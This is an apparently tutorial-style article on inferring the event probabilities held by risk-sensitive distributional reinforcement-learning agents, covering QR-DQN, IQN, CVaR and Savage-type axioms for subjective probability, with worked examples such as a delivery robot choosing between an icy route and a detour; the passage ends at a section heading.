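# Identifying the beliefs of risk-sensitive distributional reinforcement-learning policies

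## Distributional agents, tail criteria and what counts as a belief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. Most methods estimate the average total reward that follows each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole probability distribution of that total; *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) is the standard textbook. The agent can then base its choices on more than the average. For example, it can pick the action whose bad outcomes are least bad, and researchers call an agent that does this risk-sensitive.

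Identifying an agent's beliefs means inferring probabilities from its choices, then using those probabilities to predict what it will do in new situations. Caution makes this harder, because an agent that gives extra weight to disasters can act exactly like one that considers them likely.

### The return and its distribution

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in an environment state $x$ and picks an action $a$. The environment then pays a reward and moves the agent to a new environment state $x'$ with probability $P(x'\mid x,a)$, which depends on nothing earlier than $x$ and $a$. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a point onward,

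$$Z(x,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is random, since the environment is random and the policy may be too. An ordinary agent learns only its mean. A distributional agent uses the fact that $Z(x,a)$ has the same distribution as $R+\gamma Z(X',A')$, the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever the agent lands. The network that estimates these distributions is the critic.

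The spread of a learned return distribution describes randomness in the environment and in the agent's later actions. It is easily mistaken for the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates. A critic trained on ten episodes can output a narrow distribution around the wrong value, with no indication that the estimate is unreliable.

### How QR-DQN and IQN learn quantiles

The quantile of a return at level $\tau$ is the value that the return falls below with probability $\tau$. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, an agent that learns the quantiles at a fixed set of levels. It modifies the deep Q-network (DQN), an Atari-playing agent with one output per action. QR-DQN has $N$ outputs per action, and output $\theta_i(x,a)$ estimates the quantile at level $\hat\tau_i=(2i-1)/2N$. Each output represents $1/N$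 of the probability. With $N=4$ the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The Atari experiments used $N=200$.

One training step runs as follows.

1. The agent takes action $a$ in $x$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $x'$.
2. At $x'$ it finds the action $a^*$ whose $N$ quantiles have the highest average.
3. It forms $N$ targets, $r+\gamma\theta_j(x',a^*)$.
4. It compares every target with every estimate $\theta_i(x,a)$ and adjusts the estimates to reduce the loss $\rho_\tau(u)=u(\tau-\mathbb{1}[u<0])$, where $u$ is the target minus the estimate.

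The loss multiplies the absolute error by $\tau$ when the target is above the estimate and by $1-\tau$ when it is below. The paper's prose swaps these two weights, but its formula is correct. In the simplest version of the update, which uses a table instead of a network, an estimate at level 0.125 rises by 0.125 of a step when a target is above it and falls by 0.875 of a step when a target is below it. The rises and falls cancel when one target in eight is below the estimate, which is the definition of the 0.125 quantile. The full agent uses a version of the loss that is smooth near zero.

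*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* tests the table version of its algorithm in a small windy gridworld. The true distribution of returns from the start was measured with 1,000 simulated runs of a fixed policy. The algorithm then learned 32 quantiles over 10,000 episodes, and the learned distribution converged towards the measured one. This is good evidence for the update rule, but weaker evidence about a large network whose policy keeps changing while it learns. QR-DQN is still used as a base for newer work, including the agent in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025).

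*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) replaced the fixed levels with a network, IQN, that takes the level $\tau$ as an extra input. IQN uses 64 cosine functions to turn $\tau$ into a vector, multiplies that vector elementwise by the features of the environment state, and outputs the estimated quantile at that level for each action. In training, the algorithm draws one set of random levels between 0 and 1 for the estimates and another for the targets, then applies the same asymmetric loss to every pair. Eight draws of each were enough for most of the long-run benefit. The precision of the estimates depends on the size of the network and the amount of training rather than on $N$.

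QR-DQN as published and IQN in its ordinary form both act on the average of all their quantiles. To make either agent cautious, a designer averages only the low ones. For QR-DQN with 200 outputs and a tail of one tenth, those are the lowest 20. In *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping*, Bodnar, Li and colleagues (2019) described this reweighting for a robot arm but left experiments with it for later, and tested the IQN version. In that version, the designer draws the quantile levels from $[0,\alpha]$ instead of the neutral agent's $[0,1]$, both when the agent acts and when it picks $a^*$ for the training target. The levels in the loss still cover the whole range, so the critic still learns the good outcomes that the action rule leaves out.

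A cautious agent's critic therefore estimates the returns from continuing to act cautiously. For example, if the agent will turn back whenever it meets a patch of ice, the return distribution for setting out already accounts for that.

*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* tested risk-sensitive policies on six Atari games. The policy with $\alpha=0.1$ scored much better than the neutral one on Asterix and Assault, even though every policy was scored by its plain average, but it scored worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The paper leaves open why caution helped, but suggests that it may work as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which also earns more points in many games.

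### Conditional value at risk

The average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns has a name, conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, define it by the integral

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du ,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(u)$ is the quantile of $Z$ at level $u$. At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

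Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, use a small case that is easy to check by hand. A return is −2 with probability 0.01, 1 with probability 0.09, and 2 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 1.87. At $\alpha=0.1$ the worst tenth consists of the −2 and all of the 1s, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{0.01\times(-2)+0.09\times 1}{0.1}=0.7 .$$

At $\alpha=0.05$ the tail includes the −2 and only 0.04 of the 0.09 probability of a return of 1, so the same formula gives 0.4. The common gloss, "the average return given that the return is below the cut-off", gives a different value because, unlike the integral, it can't include only part of the probability at the cut-off, which is 1 here. The average of returns strictly below 1 is −2, and the average of returns at or below 1 is 0.7.

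A perfectly trained QR-DQN critic with 200 outputs would have two at −2, eighteen at 1 and the rest at 2. The lowest twenty average $(2\times(-2)+18\times 1)/20=0.7$, which is the correct value. With 32 outputs, the lowest quantile level would be about 0.016, so no output would represent the −2.

An agent that picks the action with the highest CVaR of remaining return follows the greedy CVaR rule. The rule is popular because it is easy to add to a distributional critic, and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) attributes the spread of per-step risk measures to that simplicity. However, the resulting policy does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole episode, or any other clearly defined objective. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* shows that training this way can miss both standard sequential objectives. Researchers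 are still working on better training methods. For example, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) addresses the data wasted by learning only from bad episodes.

### Acts, events and states of the world

Decision theory's vocabulary for choice under uncertainty goes back, in this form, to the statistician Leonard Savage. A state of the world is one complete way the uncertainty could resolve. An event is a set of states. An outcome is what the chooser ends up with, and an act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state.

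Take a delivery robot at a depot door. It can cross an icy yard or go the long way round on dry ground. Suppose the returns are these:

| Act | The ice would hold | The ice would give way |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −10 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 |

The rows are acts, the columns are (coarse) states of the world, and the cells are outcomes.

A whole Markov decision process fits into such a table if a single draw, $\omega$, settles all the luck in advance. For every time step, environment state and action, $\omega$ fixes the reward and the next environment state. Each $\omega$ is then a state of the world. An action, together with the policy the agent will follow afterwards, is an act because it has a definite return for each $\omega$. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) uses a similar device, a structural causal model, in which all the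 randomness is in hidden variables, and fixed functions of those variables and the agent's decision determine everything else.

The word "state" now has two meanings. Standing at the depot door is an environment state, while the ice being too thin today is part of a state of the world. Each column of the table must be headed by an event whose probability doesn't depend on the robot's route. This rules out "the robot crashes" but allows "the ice would give way under a robot that crossed".

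### Three things an agent might have beliefs about

"The robot's belief" can mean the probability of an event, such as the ice being too thin. It can also mean a transition probability, such as the chance that crossing from the depot door leads to the environment state "crashed". Or it can mean the distribution of returns, such as a one-in-ten chance that the short route returns −10. In the table above the three numbers are equal, which is one reason people confuse them.

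The critic explicitly represents only the return distribution. QR-DQN and IQN train on sampled transitions and learn return quantiles, but neither contains a transition model. Event probabilities and the structure of the environment determine the transition probabilities, which together with the rewards and the policy determine the return distribution. Different event probabilities can produce the same return distribution, so they cannot in general be recovered from it. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a −10 return could come from one patch of ice that gives way with probability 0.1, from two patches in a row that each give way with probability about 0.051 (ignoring discounting), or from a forklift collision. An observer who can also read the critic's output between the two patches can tell the first two cases apart, but cannot tell the forklift from the ice if it carries the same penalty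 and strikes at the same points.

How much an agent's choices can reveal about transitions depends on its objective. Kastner and colleagues compare an environment that has one environment state and two actions with a simplified model of it. Always choosing action $b$ gives a return spread evenly between −2 and 2 in the true environment, and exactly 0 in the model. Every policy has a mean return of 0 in both, so the difference doesn't matter to an agent that maximises the mean. The difference is large for an agent that maximises CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$, because the CVaR of always choosing $b$ is −1.8 in the true environment and 0 in the model. A risk-averse agent's choices can therefore reveal information about the spread of returns that a risk-neutral agent's choices do not.

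Another of their theorems limits this. If two models give every policy the same return distribution, a policy that is optimal in one is optimal in the other under any risk measure, so optimal choices in that environment can't show which model an agent has learned. An observer can get around this by changing the rewards so that outcomes that used to give the same reward now give different ones.

### Attributing a belief and finding one

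Someone who says "the robot believes the ice is thin" could also mean either of two quite different things. One is that the robot behaves as if it believed this. Bellot and colleagues use this reading, which they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The test of such an as-if belief is whether it predicts behaviour. For example, a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and describing it this way helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. In Bellot and colleagues' formal version, a belief is any probabilistic statement that follows from a model that tracks the agent's behaviour, and they explicitly make no claim about what the agent is like inside.

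The other claim is that the network stores the belief, meaning that some quantity inside it tracks the probability that the ice is thin, and changing that quantity would change the robot's route. Behaviour alone cannot establish this claim about mechanism. Establishing it requires looking inside the network, and preferably intervening there.

A distributional agent satisfies the stronger claim for its beliefs about returns, but perhaps not for its other beliefs. Anyone with access to the critic can read off the quantiles of the return distribution, and the action rule uses those same quantiles. But the network may not store the probability that the ice would give way as a separate quantity, even if the robot's choices fit such a probability perfectly.

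### Why did the robot take the long way round?

Say the robot goes round, and the observer knows the returns in the table. Write $p$ for the probability that the ice would give way. If the robot maximises its mean return, the short route is worth $10-20p$ to it, and it prefers the long route only if $p$ is above 0.2. If instead it maximises CVaR at level $\alpha$, and $p$ is no larger than $\alpha$, the short route is worth

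$$\frac{p\times(-10)+(\alpha-p)\times 10}{\alpha}=10-20\,\frac{p}{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=0.1$ the robot takes the detour when $p$ exceeds 0.02. A neutral robot with $p=0.25$ and a cautious robot with $p=0.025$ both value the short route at 5. Changing the crash penalty or the length of the detour does not make them behave differently, because the short route's value depends on $p$ and $\alpha$ only through the ratio $p/\alpha$.

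The cautious robot's as-if belief can differ from its stored belief by a factor of ten. If its critic has 200 outputs, five of them are at −10, which gives a stored probability of 2.5 percent. An observer who assumes that the robot maximises its mean return, as Bellot and colleagues assume of their agents, will attribute to it a belief of 25 percent. An as-if belief is always relative to a decision rule, so an observer who assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong belief.

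CVaR makes an agent's beliefs harder to identify than other forms of caution would, because it expresses caution through probabilities, which also express the beliefs. In expected utility theory, a cautious agent adjusts how much it values each outcome (a loss of 10 hurts more than a gain of 10 pleases) and leaves the probabilities alone. Dabney and colleagues point out in the IQN paper that CVaR belongs to a rival theory by the economist Menahem Yaari, in which the agent adjusts the probabilities instead.

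The two explanations predict different choices in other situations. Suppose the robot can also use a goods lift, with the same returns of 10 and −10, and both versions have learned that it jams one time in twenty. The neutral robot values the lift at 9 and rides it. The cautious one values it at 0 and takes the long way again. An operator who has concluded from the yard that the robot only overestimates the risk of ice will wrongly expect it to ride the lift.

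Mistakes of this kind occur in practice. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage gambling task. On average, a model with CVaR fitted only slightly better than a mean-only model, and it was the better model for 40.2 percent of people. Many of that minority, though, appeared strongly risk-averse, with $\alpha$ below 0.2, and the mean-only model had attributed their behaviour to slow learning or to a habit of repeating the last choice. Gagne and Dayan then simulated a chooser whose favoured option gets worse. With the learning rate held fixed, it switched to the alternative on trial 10 when $\alpha$ was 1, and on trials 11, 12 and 13 when $\alpha$ was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their model applies CVaR to the chooser's uncertainty about the reward probabilities, which a QR-DQN critic does not represent, so these numbers do not apply to such agents, although the same kind of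 misattribution could occur with them.

Bodnar and colleagues trained a robot arm that earned 1 for a successful grasp and 0 for a failed one, and lost 0.01 for each time step. They reasoned that a robot which considered only the worst case would probably end the episode at once, since quitting incurs no penalty, and they saw this behaviour in their most conservative policies. To an observer, quitting immediately looks like certainty that the grasp will fail.

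Observing more of an agent's choices can help identify its beliefs, if they are the right choices. Savage proved that a sufficiently rich set of preferences determines a single probability for every event, but his theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility, and an agent that maximises CVaR with $\alpha$ below 1 generally does not.

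## The conditions under which choices fix a unique probability

Savage published his theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, trace it to two older results. Bruno de Finetti had derived probabilities from bets, using money as the measure of value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived utilities, numbers for how much a chooser values each outcome, by taking the probabilities as given. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a single ranking of acts.

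### Savage's axioms

The ranking covers every possible act, including acts that nobody will ever offer. An event is null if the chooser never cares what an act yields there. The axioms are:

- P1 (ordering): the chooser can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- P2 (the sure-thing principle): if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, swapping those shared outcomes for other shared outcomes does not change which act the chooser prefers.
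- P3 (monotonicity): putting a better outcome in place of a worse one throughout an event improves the act, unless the event is null.
- P4 (comparative likelihood): which of two events the chooser would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- P5 (non-triviality): the chooser prefers some outcome to some other.
- P6 (small-event continuity): if the chooser prefers $f$ to $g$, then for any outcome $x$ there is a way to divide the world into finitely many events so that changing either act to $x$ on any one of them does not alter the preference.
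- P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many different outcomes, and matters only for those.

P2 is the controversial condition. Pawitan and Lee explain it with a three-horse race. Someone who would rather win \$100 if horse A wins than if horse B wins must also prefer a bet that pays \$100 if A or C wins to one that pays \$100 if B or C wins, because both bets pay the same if C wins.

Bets order events by likelihood, with event $X$ counting as more likely than event $Y$ if the chooser would rather receive the good prize when $X$ happens than when $Y$ happens. The first five axioms make this ordering a qualitative probability, which ranks events but does not yet assign them numbers. The ordering is complete and transitive, no event ranks below the impossible one, and combining $X$ and $Y$ each with the same third event, disjoint from both, does not change which ranks higher.

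### How P6 turns an ordering into numbers

Suppose the chooser thinks $X$ more likely than $Z$. P6 implies that the world can be cut into pieces so small that $X$ is still more likely than $Z$ plus any one piece. Savage argued for this by saying that one can always toss a coin many more times. Each sequence of heads and tails is a piece, and the coin need not be fair.

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, sketches the rest of the proof. The axioms guarantee, for every $n$, a division of the world into $n$ events that the chooser considers equally likely. Let $k(X,n)$ be the largest number of these pieces that together are no more likely than $X$. Then

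$$P(X)=\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{k(X,n)}{n}.$$

Suppose a chooser assigns probability 0.025 to the ice giving way. With ten pieces, a bet on the ice giving way is worse than a bet on one piece, so $k=0$ and the probability is below 0.1. With a hundred pieces, $k=2$, so the probability is between 0.02 and 0.03. With a thousand, $k=25$. Neth compares this to measuring the area of a figure by counting the squares it covers on finer and finer graph paper.

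P6 can hold only if there are infinitely many states of the world. If there are finitely many, some non-null event is the least likely. P6 would then require dividing the world into events that are each less likely than that one. Those events would all have to be null, but they can't all be null because together they make up the whole world. Neth therefore treats P6 as a condition for measuring beliefs precisely, not as a requirement of rationality.

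### What exactly is unique

A chooser who satisfies the axioms ranks acts by expected utility, $\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$ when there are finitely many states. The probability $P$ is unique, and the utility $u$ is unique apart from its zero point and its unit. But Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, stresses that $P$ is unique only if utility does not depend on the state. For any other probability $q$ that is positive in every state,

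$$P(s)\,u(f(s))=q(s)\cdot\frac{P(s)}{q(s)}\,u(f(s)).$$

The right-hand side describes a chooser with belief $q$ who values the same outcome differently in different states. For example, the risk-neutral delivery robot with a 0.25 probability that the ice gives way values the short route at 5 and the long route at 6. These values stay the same if we instead attribute to it a probability of 0.5 and count returns 1.5 times when the ice holds and 0.5 times when it gives way. The short route is then worth $0.5\times 15+0.5\times(-5)=5$ and the long one $0.5\times 9+0.5\times 3=6$. All other acts keep their values too, so no choice between acts could distinguish the two descriptions. Choices also cannot distinguish an event of probability zero from an event in which the chooser is indifferent to every outcome.

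A person's bets can be consistent with more than one probability for the same event. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives an ordinary example, adapted from earlier work by Mark Schervish and colleagues. Two currencies trade one for one if event $E$ occurs, and otherwise one unit of the second is worth two of the first. A person whose bets in the first currency give $E$ a probability of 1/2 will make bets in the second that give it 1/3. The bets do not show which currency has a stable value.

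One reply, from the economist Jacques Drèze, is to study choosers who can influence which state occurs. How they use that influence as the stakes change gives an observer extra information, but this approach abandons the set-up in which the probabilities of the columns do not depend on the act. Another reply is to admit evidence other than choices, such as what people say they believe. This reply works better for an artificial agent than for a person, because someone with access to the code can check that the action rule uses only the returns, with no multiplier that varies with the ice, although an observer who does not know the reward function still has the problem.

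Baccelli replies that the objection is weaker outside expected utility theory. The trick requires one multiplier per state that works for every act. Many other decision rules weight the states differently for different acts, so a multiplier that works for one act fails for another. Under some assumptions, including enough variety in the weights, he proves that no state-dependent alternative remains. CVaR with $\alpha$ below 1 is such a rule, since it puts extra weight on whichever states are worst for the act. His proof doesn't cover CVaR directly, because it assumes that every state always gets some weight, and CVaR gives none to states outside the tail. He also points out that the weights recovered from such rules mix belief with attitudes such as caution.

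### Finite worlds

Without P6, an ordering of events may fit many probabilities. If the only events are "the ice would hold" and "the ice would give way", and the robot would rather bet on the ice holding, then any probability between 0.5 and 1 that the ice would hold fits this preference.

An ordering may also fit no probability at all. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed this in 1959 with a world of five states. One way to build their kind of example is to give states $a,b,c,d,e$ the weights 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 and to rank events by total weight. Events with no state in common then tie in exactly four cases. Break the ties like this:

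| More likely | Less likely | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| $\{d\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ | 7 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,d\}$ | 9 |
| $\{a,e\}$ | $\{c,d\}$ | 12 |
| $\{a,c,d\}$ | $\{b,e\}$ | 14 |

Two overlapping events are ranked by removing the states they share and comparing what remains. The resulting ordering is a qualitative probability, but no probability agrees with it. If one did, the left-hand event in each of the four rows would be more probable than the right-hand event, so the left column would have the larger total probability. But the totals must be equal, because each column contains $a$, $c$ and $d$ twice and $b$ and $e$ once.

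Theorists have found conditions that give a unique probability on a finite set. *Axioms for Unique Subjective Probability on Finite Sets* (1989) discusses three systems of such conditions, all extending a condition by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Neth finds these kinds of conditions complicated and lacking the intuitive appeal of P6.

The older alternative is to have finely graded outcomes instead of finely divisible events. The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked this way in 1926. Find a best outcome $b$, a worst outcome $w$ and a sure outcome $m$ such that the chooser is indifferent between $m$ and a bet that yields $b$ if $E$ occurs and $w$ if not. Then

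$$P(E)=\frac{u(m)-u(w)}{u(b)-u(w)}.$$

Two states are enough for choices to fix a unique probability. If the risk-neutral robot is indifferent between a sure 5 and the short route, it assigns probability $(5+10)/(10+10)=0.75$ to the ice holding.

A condition that requires a rich set of outcomes suits reinforcement learning, because an experimenter can usually vary a reward as finely as she likes but may find it hard to divide states of the world, such as the weather, as finely. However, the formula depends on expected utility, so for the cautious robot it again gives a probability of the ice breaking that is ten times the stored one.

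### Beliefs without expected utility

People often violate expected utility even when they seem to be using the stated probabilities correctly. The standard example comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer one million dollars for certain to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices, and together they violate P2.

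Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, derived beliefs for choosers like these. They dropped P2, kept P1, P3, P5 and P6, and strengthened P4 to P4\*. The new axiom applies when a chooser must assign a better prize to one of two disjoint events and a worse prize to the other, with outcomes fixed everywhere else. If the chooser prefers the better prize on the first event, P4\* requires the same preference for any other pair of better and worse prizes and any other outcomes elsewhere. Together, the axioms yield a unique probability and a ranking of probability distributions over outcomes. The ranking must be continuous, and a distribution must rank higher whenever probability moves from a worse outcome to a better one, but the ranking needn't follow expected utility.

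Neth derives a unique probability from even weaker conditions. They apply only to bets with two outcomes, so a chooser may rank more complicated acts inconsistently or not at all. The ordering of events by bets must still be a qualitative probability, and the conditions include a version of P6.

Chew and Sagi (2005), in *Event Exchangeability*, start from indifference. Two disjoint events are exchangeable if swapping the outcomes on them never matters to the chooser, whatever the outcomes are there and elsewhere. One event is at least as likely as another, disjoint one if it contains a part exchangeable with the other. Three axioms then suffice for a unique probability:

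- Axiom A: no endless sequence of disjoint, non-null events exists in which each is exchangeable with the next.
- Axiom C: of any two disjoint events, one contains a part exchangeable with the other.
- Axiom N: if two disjoint events are exchangeable and a further disjoint, non-null event is added to one of them, no part of the other is exchangeable with the enlarged event.

Chew and Sagi's theorem requires neither continuity nor monotonicity, but in a finite world Axiom C implies that all non-null states are equally likely. *A Parsimonious Theory of Subjective Probability* (Chew, Sagi and Wang, 2021) removed this restriction by comparing whole collections of events.

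They give the example of an urn with purple, red, orange and teal balls. Suppose "purple or red" is exchangeable with orange, "purple or orange" with teal, and "purple or teal" with "red or orange". Then the probabilities of purple, red, orange and teal must be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Three indifferences fix these probabilities without requiring infinitely many states, but only because the urn happens to contain events of exactly equal probability. If no two non-null events were exchangeable, the method would reveal almost nothing about the probabilities.

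Chew and colleagues also use exchangeability to answer the objection from state-dependent utility. They define the chooser's subjective probability as the unique one that makes exchangeable events equally likely. This definition selects $P$ over the rival $q$, under which equally probable events need not be exchangeable. Because the choice between them is made by definition, someone who thinks that utility varies with the state can reject the definition.

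### CVaR against the axioms

Suppose an agent has a probability over events, its utility equals the return, and it ranks acts by CVaR at some $\alpha$ below 1. Suppose also that for every number between 0 and 1, some event has that probability.

| Axiom | Holds? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Yes | Every act gets one number |
| P2 | No | Shared outcomes affect what is in the tail |
| P3 | No | Improvements outside the tail don't count |
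| P4 | Yes | Changing the prizes only rescales the value of a bet |
| P5 | Yes | A sure 10 beats a sure 0 |
| P6 | Yes | A change on a small enough event moves CVaR only slightly |

To see P2 fail at $\alpha=0.1$, let events $A$ and $B$ have probability 0.05 each and $C$ the remaining 0.9.

| Act | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| $g$ | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| $f'$ | 0 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
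| $g'$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The agent prefers $f$ to $g$. Both acts yield 10 on $C$, and lowering that shared outcome to 2 reverses the preference. Before the change, the tail of $g$ consists of $A$ and $B$. Afterwards, $C$ makes up the whole tail of $g'$, so the outcomes of 4 no longer count.

CVaR violates P3. An act that yields 0 on $A$ and $B$ and 2 on $C$ has a CVaR of 0. Raising the outcome on $C$ to 10 leaves the CVaR at 0, even though $C$ has a probability of 90 percent and so is not null. CVaR does satisfy a weaker form of monotonicity, since an improvement never lowers it.

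If all outcomes lie between −10 and 10, changing an act on an event of probability $\delta$ moves its CVaR by at most $20\delta/\alpha$, which is $200\delta$ here. The CVaRs of $f$ and $g$ differ by 1, so any division into more than 200 equally likely pieces is fine enough for P6.

P4 holds, but it gives only a coarse ordering of events. A bet that pays 1 on an event $E$ and 0 otherwise has a CVaR of $\max\!\left(0,\,(P(E)-1+\alpha)/\alpha\right)$, so at $\alpha=0.1$ every event with a probability of up to 0.9 ties with the impossible event. The ordering also isn't a qualitative probability, because adding the same disjoint event to both sides can break a tie. A bet on $A$ ties with a bet on the impossible event, but a bet on $A \cup C$ is worth 0.5 and a bet on $C$ is worth 0. Neth's theorem therefore doesn't apply either, even though it allows for irrational choosers.

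Machina and Schmeidler's theorem does not apply to an agent that values a bet by the mean of its worst tenth of returns, because the agent violates both P3 and P4\*. P4\* requires that a preference between betting on one event and betting on another not depend on the payoffs elsewhere. Let $D$ and $F$ be disjoint events with probabilities 0.05 and 0.02, and compare a bet that pays 4 on $D$ and 0 on $F$ with one that pays 0 on $D$ and 4 on $F$. If both bets pay −10 everywhere else, the agent is indifferent between them, because the worst tenth of returns is −10 either way. If both pay 10 everywhere else, it prefers the bet on $D$, which it values at 5, to the bet on $F$, which it values at 3.8.

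Whether Chew and Sagi's axioms hold depends on $\alpha$. Any two disjoint events that both have a probability of at least $\alpha$ are exchangeable, because either of them can fill the tail alone. At $\alpha=0.1$, an event of probability 0.2 is exchangeable with another of 0.2 and also with one of 0.3, which contradicts Axiom N. When $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, two disjoint events can both have a probability of at least $\alpha$ only if each has probability exactly 0.5. All three axioms then hold, and the theorem applies as stated. Cautious agents usually have an $\alpha$ well below 0.5.

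In the four-colour urn, an agent with $\alpha=0.1$ reveals little about its probabilities through its choices. Each colour is likely enough to fill the tail by itself, so the agent ranks acts by their worst outcome and treats purple and teal as interchangeable. It would make the same choices among bets on the colours if all four had probability 0.25.

Choices that violate an axiom may not fit any single probability. In an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically don't care which colour they bet on within an urn, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No probability fits that pattern, because each colour in each urn would have to get 0.5, which would give them no reason to prefer the first urn.

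CVaR, by contrast, gives the same value to any two acts with the same distribution of returns, so the agent's choices depend on its probabilities throughout, even where the axioms fail. Chew and Sagi discuss another such case, from the economist Simon Grant. A mother has one indivisible present for two children, and she likes a fair draw best. She is as happy with a 40 percent chance for the first child as with a 60 percent chance, so Axiom N fails, although she is plainly reasoning with probabilities. Adding the possibility that neither child gets anything would probably restore the axiom.

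The theorems of Savage, Schmeidler and Machina, and Neth therefore don't cover a CVaR agent, and Chew and Sagi's covers one only for large $\alpha$. But none of these theorems implies that the agent's beliefs can't be recovered. They assume very little about how the chooser decides. An observer who already knows that the agent uses CVaR can use that knowledge in place of the missing axioms and infer the agent's probabilities from its choices among suitable acts.

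### What the theorems demand and a trained policy lacks

- A complete ranking. A trained policy picks one action in each environment state, which shows that this action beat the alternatives but not how the alternatives compare. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) makes a similar point about human choosers, who normally face only a few acts. Savage thought it reasonable to assume that a rational person could compare any two hypothetical ones.
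- Arbitrary acts. The depot door offers two routes, not a bet that pays 10 if the ice gives way and 0 otherwise. An experimenter can create that bet by changing the rewards, but the critic has learned returns under the old rewards. The robot would need retraining before its choice reflected the new bet.
- Exact choices. Exchangeability and Savage's equal pieces both rest on indifference. A policy that must output one action picks something even at a tie, and learning error or deliberate exploration may decide what. Even a perfectly trained QR-DQN critic with 200 outputs is limited, because it places the same five outputs on a disaster of probability 0.024 as on one of 0.025.
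- Unlimited data. Savage's probability is a limit over ever finer divisions of the world. Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes objected in 1954, in a passage that Chew and colleagues quote, that "no one can ever compare an infinite list of alternatives". With a finite record of choices, an observer should expect a range of probabilities and not a single number.

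## What the choices of a CVaR agent reveal about event probabilities

Suppose an agent makes a single decision and ranks acts by CVaR at some level $\alpha$. The observer knows this rule, though she may not know the level, and she knows what every act returns in every state of the world. She also has the agent's complete ranking of acts, without mistakes. No real record is this good, and a poorer record cannot reveal anything that this one does not.

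A complete ranking of acts also determines each act's CVaR. The CVaR of a sure return is that return itself, so an act's CVaR equals the sure return that the agent ranks equally with it.

### Bets and penalty acts

A unit bet on an event $A$ pays 1 if $A$ occurs and 0 otherwise. The zeros fill a share $(1-P(A))/\alpha$ of the tail, or all of it if that comes to 1 or more, so the bet is worth

$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-P(A)}{\alpha}\right).$$

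At $\alpha=0.1$, every bet on an event of probability 0.9 or less is worth 0, so these bets tie and cannot be used to rank the events by probability.

A penalty act costs a fixed amount if a named event occurs and nothing otherwise. With a cost of 1, the bad outcomes now fall on $A$ itself, and the act is worth

$$-\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{P(A)}{\alpha}\right).$$

At $\alpha=0.1$, penalty acts on events of probability 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07 are worth −0.1, −0.3 and −0.7. The agent prefers penalties on rarer events, so its choices rank all three probabilities correctly. On any event of probability 0.1 or more, the penalty act is worth −1, the same as losing 1 for certain.

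A bet on $A$ gives the same returns as a guaranteed return of 1 plus a penalty act on "not $A$", so penalty acts on the opposite events reveal everything that bets do. At $\alpha=0.1$, bets distinguish between events more probable than 0.9, and penalty acts distinguish between events less probable than 0.1. Neither can distinguish between events with probabilities in between. If $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the two ranges overlap, and the probability of any event can be measured with at least one of the two acts.

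The same pair of formulas appears in betting theory as the pari-mutuel model, which *A study of the Pari-Mutuel Model* (Montes, Miranda and Destercke, 2017) traces to horse racing. A ticket that pays 1 if a certain horse wins has a fair price equal to the horse's probability of winning, $P_0$. With a markup of $\delta$, the house charges $(1+\delta)P_0$, up to a maximum of 1. Setting $1+\delta=1/\alpha$ makes this price equal to the size of the penalty value above. At $\alpha=0.1$ the house charges ten times the fair price, up to that maximum, so a ticket on any horse with at least a one-in-ten chance costs the full 1, and the prices don't show which of two such horses the house considers more likely to win.

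### CVaR as a worst-case mean

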